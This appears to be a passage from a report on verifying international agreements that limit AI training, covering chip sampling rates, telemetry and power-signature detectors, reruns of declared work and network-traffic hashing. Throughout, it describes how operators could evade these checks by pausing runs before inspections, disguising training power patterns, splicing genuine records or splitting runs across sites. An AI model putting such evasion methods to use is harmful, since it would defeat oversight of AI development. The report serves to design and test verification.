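An operator might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Suppose a run occupies 10% of the chips for one month, and inspectors examine 22 chips a month. They have a 90% chance of picking at least one chip used in the run. If the operator uses 1% of the chips for ten months instead, each chip picked is a tenth as likely to be one used in the run, but inspectors pick 220 chips before the run ends, so the detection probability is still 89%. Shavit found that stretching a run a hundredfold lowered a 90% detection probability by less than 5%.

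Using more chips for less time doesn't help hide a run either. With a snapshot every ten days, a run on 100 chips for 30 days leaves evidence on about 95 of them, while a run on 300 chips for ten days leaves evidence on about 190.

Several figures in the table are out of date. Chip makers now sell faster chips than the H100, and stocks have grown since 2022, when the world had fewer than 2 million such chips by Shavit's estimate. Training runs have also grown. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an openly released model from 2025, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as PaLM. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), gives that estimate and newer values for the formula.

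The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It measures chips in H100-equivalents of 989 trillion operations a second and discusses sites with more than 100,000 of them. At full speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days, or 32 chips running for a year. With Shavit's snapshot rate and monitoring period, inspectors at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need to examine about 7,560 chips a year for a 90% detection probability, or 9,830 for 95%. If training used half of each chip's capacity, the run would occupy twice as many chips, and examining 3,780 a year would be enough for 90%.

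Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so 7,560 inspections would take up to eight inspectors for this one site. Shavit estimated that detecting a run ten times as large, anywhere among 10 million chips three times as fast as the H100, would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA has. The draft treaty's lower limit would multiply that number by about ten.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires continuous verification at every declared site, rather than periodic samples. Verification would use some combination of inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, features built into the chips, declarations of the work done, and reruns of that work. If these methods can't provide enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off. Sensitive sites, such as military data centers, could have less intrusive checks, which would make the treaty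 easier to accept but might look unfair to other operators.

### Correlated checks, warnings and altered records

The figure of 299 checks assumes that inspectors pick each chip-hour independently. If they check 299 chips during the same hour, they have at most a 10% chance of catching the run in the example, because it is under way only 10% of the time. If they check ten chips at each of 30 random moments, they make 300 checks but have only about an 87% chance of catching it, because checks made at the same moment mostly repeat the same information about whether a run is in progress.

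Advance warning can reduce the detection probability to zero. Developers routinely save their progress during training so that they can resume after a fault, and an operator could use these saves to pause a run before inspectors arrive. A paused run may leave nothing visible on the chips, whereas undeclared enrichment leaves uranium that the operator has to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as deployable now, but notes that it is labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Records or meters that cover the time between visits are therefore more useful for detecting training than for counting chips.

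Those records have to be hard to alter. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. As with seals on nuclear containers, inspecting more chips won't help if an operator finds a method that leaves no trace. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing features that could withstand a capable state would take two to five years, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress.

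### Recognizing training from counters and electric current

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether readings that chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, can reveal training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, including training that they had disguised in 20 ways. Their software classified work as training or something else with 98.2% accuracy. It correctly labeled 98.9% of training but mislabeled 3.1% of other work as training. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises when the software had no earlier examples of them.

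At the hypothetical site, these rates increase the sample size much only if the disguise is good. Inspectors need 302 checks instead of 299 with 98.9% recognition, and 696 with 43%. False alarms are a bigger problem, since 299 checks at a site with no hidden training would produce about nine. A single alarm therefore can't count as detection, and inspectors need a second, more reliable test. The method also depends on readings that the operator can't falsify.

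A meter owned by the inspector avoids that last problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses five-second recordings of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that this method recognized training with 97% accuracy on unseen model families. Some disguises reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, but a second test that looks for each weight update raised it to at least 98%.

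Kimpson takes the opposite approach. The inspector records only the permitted work and flags anything that looks different, so nobody has to anticipate every way of disguising training. In a trial on one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to set a stricter threshold or monitor only a sample of chips.

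The trial also used a small model on a single chip, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who adapts to the monitor. The recordings of permitted work are another weakness. If they leave out some permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms, which alert inspectors to the problem, but if the operator contaminates them with training, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Testing the monitor on known training exposes only some of these failures.

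### Recognizing training from a whole site's power

One meter on a data center's power supply would be easier to install than thousands of probes. In large training runs, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, often about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In five-minute recordings, the software detected at least 96% of runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1% false alarm rate.

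The best disguise Kimpson and colleagues found hid the training run in up to 73% of recordings. A day contains 288 recordings, so if each were an independent test and one alarm were enough, the operator would have no realistic chance of escaping detection for a day. But at a 1% false alarm rate per recording, a site with no undeclared training would set off about three alarms a day. With a stricter rule that allowed a false alarm in 0.1% of runs, they still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs within a day.

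The disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267% in small-scale tests. A run that would have filled 1% of a site's chip-time would then fill 1.9% to 3.7%, and inspectors who could recognize it would need 81 to 154 random checks instead of 299.

All the power data in this study are simulated, and the simulated run accounts for 90% of the peak power drawn by the site's AI work. A run on 10% of the chips, as in the hypothetical example, would leave a much fainter rhythm. Other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector.

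### Accounting for all the chip-time

Inspectors can also ask the operator to account for everything the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an operator would argue that, after inspectors have verified the declared work, too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited run.

To rule out a training run of 10^24 FLOP over a year at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.03% of the chip-time. It is also hard to estimate how much chip-time declared work needs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that useful work can take up anything from less than 1% to about 90% of a chip's capacity, depending on the task and how well engineers have set it up. An operator could therefore hide other work by exaggerating how inefficiently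 the declared work runs.

Measuring a site's total energy use isn't enough to rule out hidden computing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing a perfect power meter could not rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the site's declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule that kept total energy the same could hide at least 41%. The tightest restrictions they considered, which included rerunning declared work under the observed conditions, lowered the worst-case figure to 5.9%.

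At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 5.9% of a year's capacity is about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 180 times the draft treaty's limit. The uncertainty grows with the size of the site while the goal amount stays fixed, as at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant.

### Rerunning declared work and recording network traffic

To check a declaration, inspectors can pick random parts of the work and repeat them on computers that both sides trust. For a training run, they start from one saved version of the weights, train on the declared data and see whether the result is close to the next saved version. Small hardware variations add up, so the match is never perfect and inspectors have to allow some difference.

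*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives an example with 1,000 blocks of computation, 100 of them falsified. Rerunning ten random blocks gives a detection probability of about 65%. Rerunning 29 would raise it to 95%, according to the exact formula used for drums and fuel assemblies.

A careful forger would falsify far fewer than 100 blocks. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could join genuine records from different runs, leaving errors only at the joins. If just one of the 1,000 blocks contains an error, 29 random reruns have a 2.9% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also checking every part of the record with tests that take little computation. Some of these tests exist, but researchers have tried them only in limited experiments, and nobody has proved that they would expose every forgery.

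Network traffic provides another independent record. Storing all of it is impractical. Baker and colleagues estimate that a recorder on one fast server connection would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that sends inspectors only hashes of the data entering and leaving a site. The operator keeps the data and has to produce whichever records the inspectors later pick. If 0.1% of the records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

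The device is still a design, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to make it infeasible to send a secretly trained model out of the site unnoticed, but it wouldn't stop the training itself. For the device to work as intended, inspectors would also have to make sure that the site has no other connection and that nobody carries the model out on a drive.

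### Reinforcement learning, inference and training across sites

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers adjust its weights according to the results. The attempts are inference, so much of the run can look like permitted work. If only a fifth of the chip-time in the hypothetical run goes to adjusting weights, and inspectors can recognize only that part, the recognizable share of the site's chip-time falls from 1% to 0.2% and the required sample rises from 299 to 1,497.

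Reinforcement learning also complicates reruns. One defense against forged transcripts is to make the operator commit to the training data, or to a random order for it, before the run begins. The operator can't do that in reinforcement learning when the model generates the data as it learns.

Some large-scale inference may itself be dangerous, for instance if an existing model does research toward a more powerful one. Detecting this requires knowing what the model is working on. Power readings are unlikely to reveal that, and operators may want to keep it confidential. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but progress since then has weakened that judgment.

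If connections between groups of chips are too slow for training but fast enough for inference, inspectors have less need to determine which of the two the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. They consider this especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. But they also expect methods for training over slow connections to improve, which would make such limits less effective.

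The same methods could let an operator divide a run among several sites. If the hypothetical run is spread evenly over ten equal sites, it fills 0.1% of the chip-time at each, and 299 checks at one site have a 26% chance of finding it. Inspectors can restore the 95% chance of detection by making about 300 checks at each of the ten sites, if they can still recognize the smaller pieces. Shavit similarly suggests treating all operators as one large owner when several might be cooperating, but considers this practical only for the largest runs.

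This sampling would miss very small groups of chips, because the draft treaty exempts groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents. A group of 16 would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP on its own. The treaty forbids owners from linking such groups for prohibited training, but inspectors who sample only declared sites can't tell whether anyone has done so.
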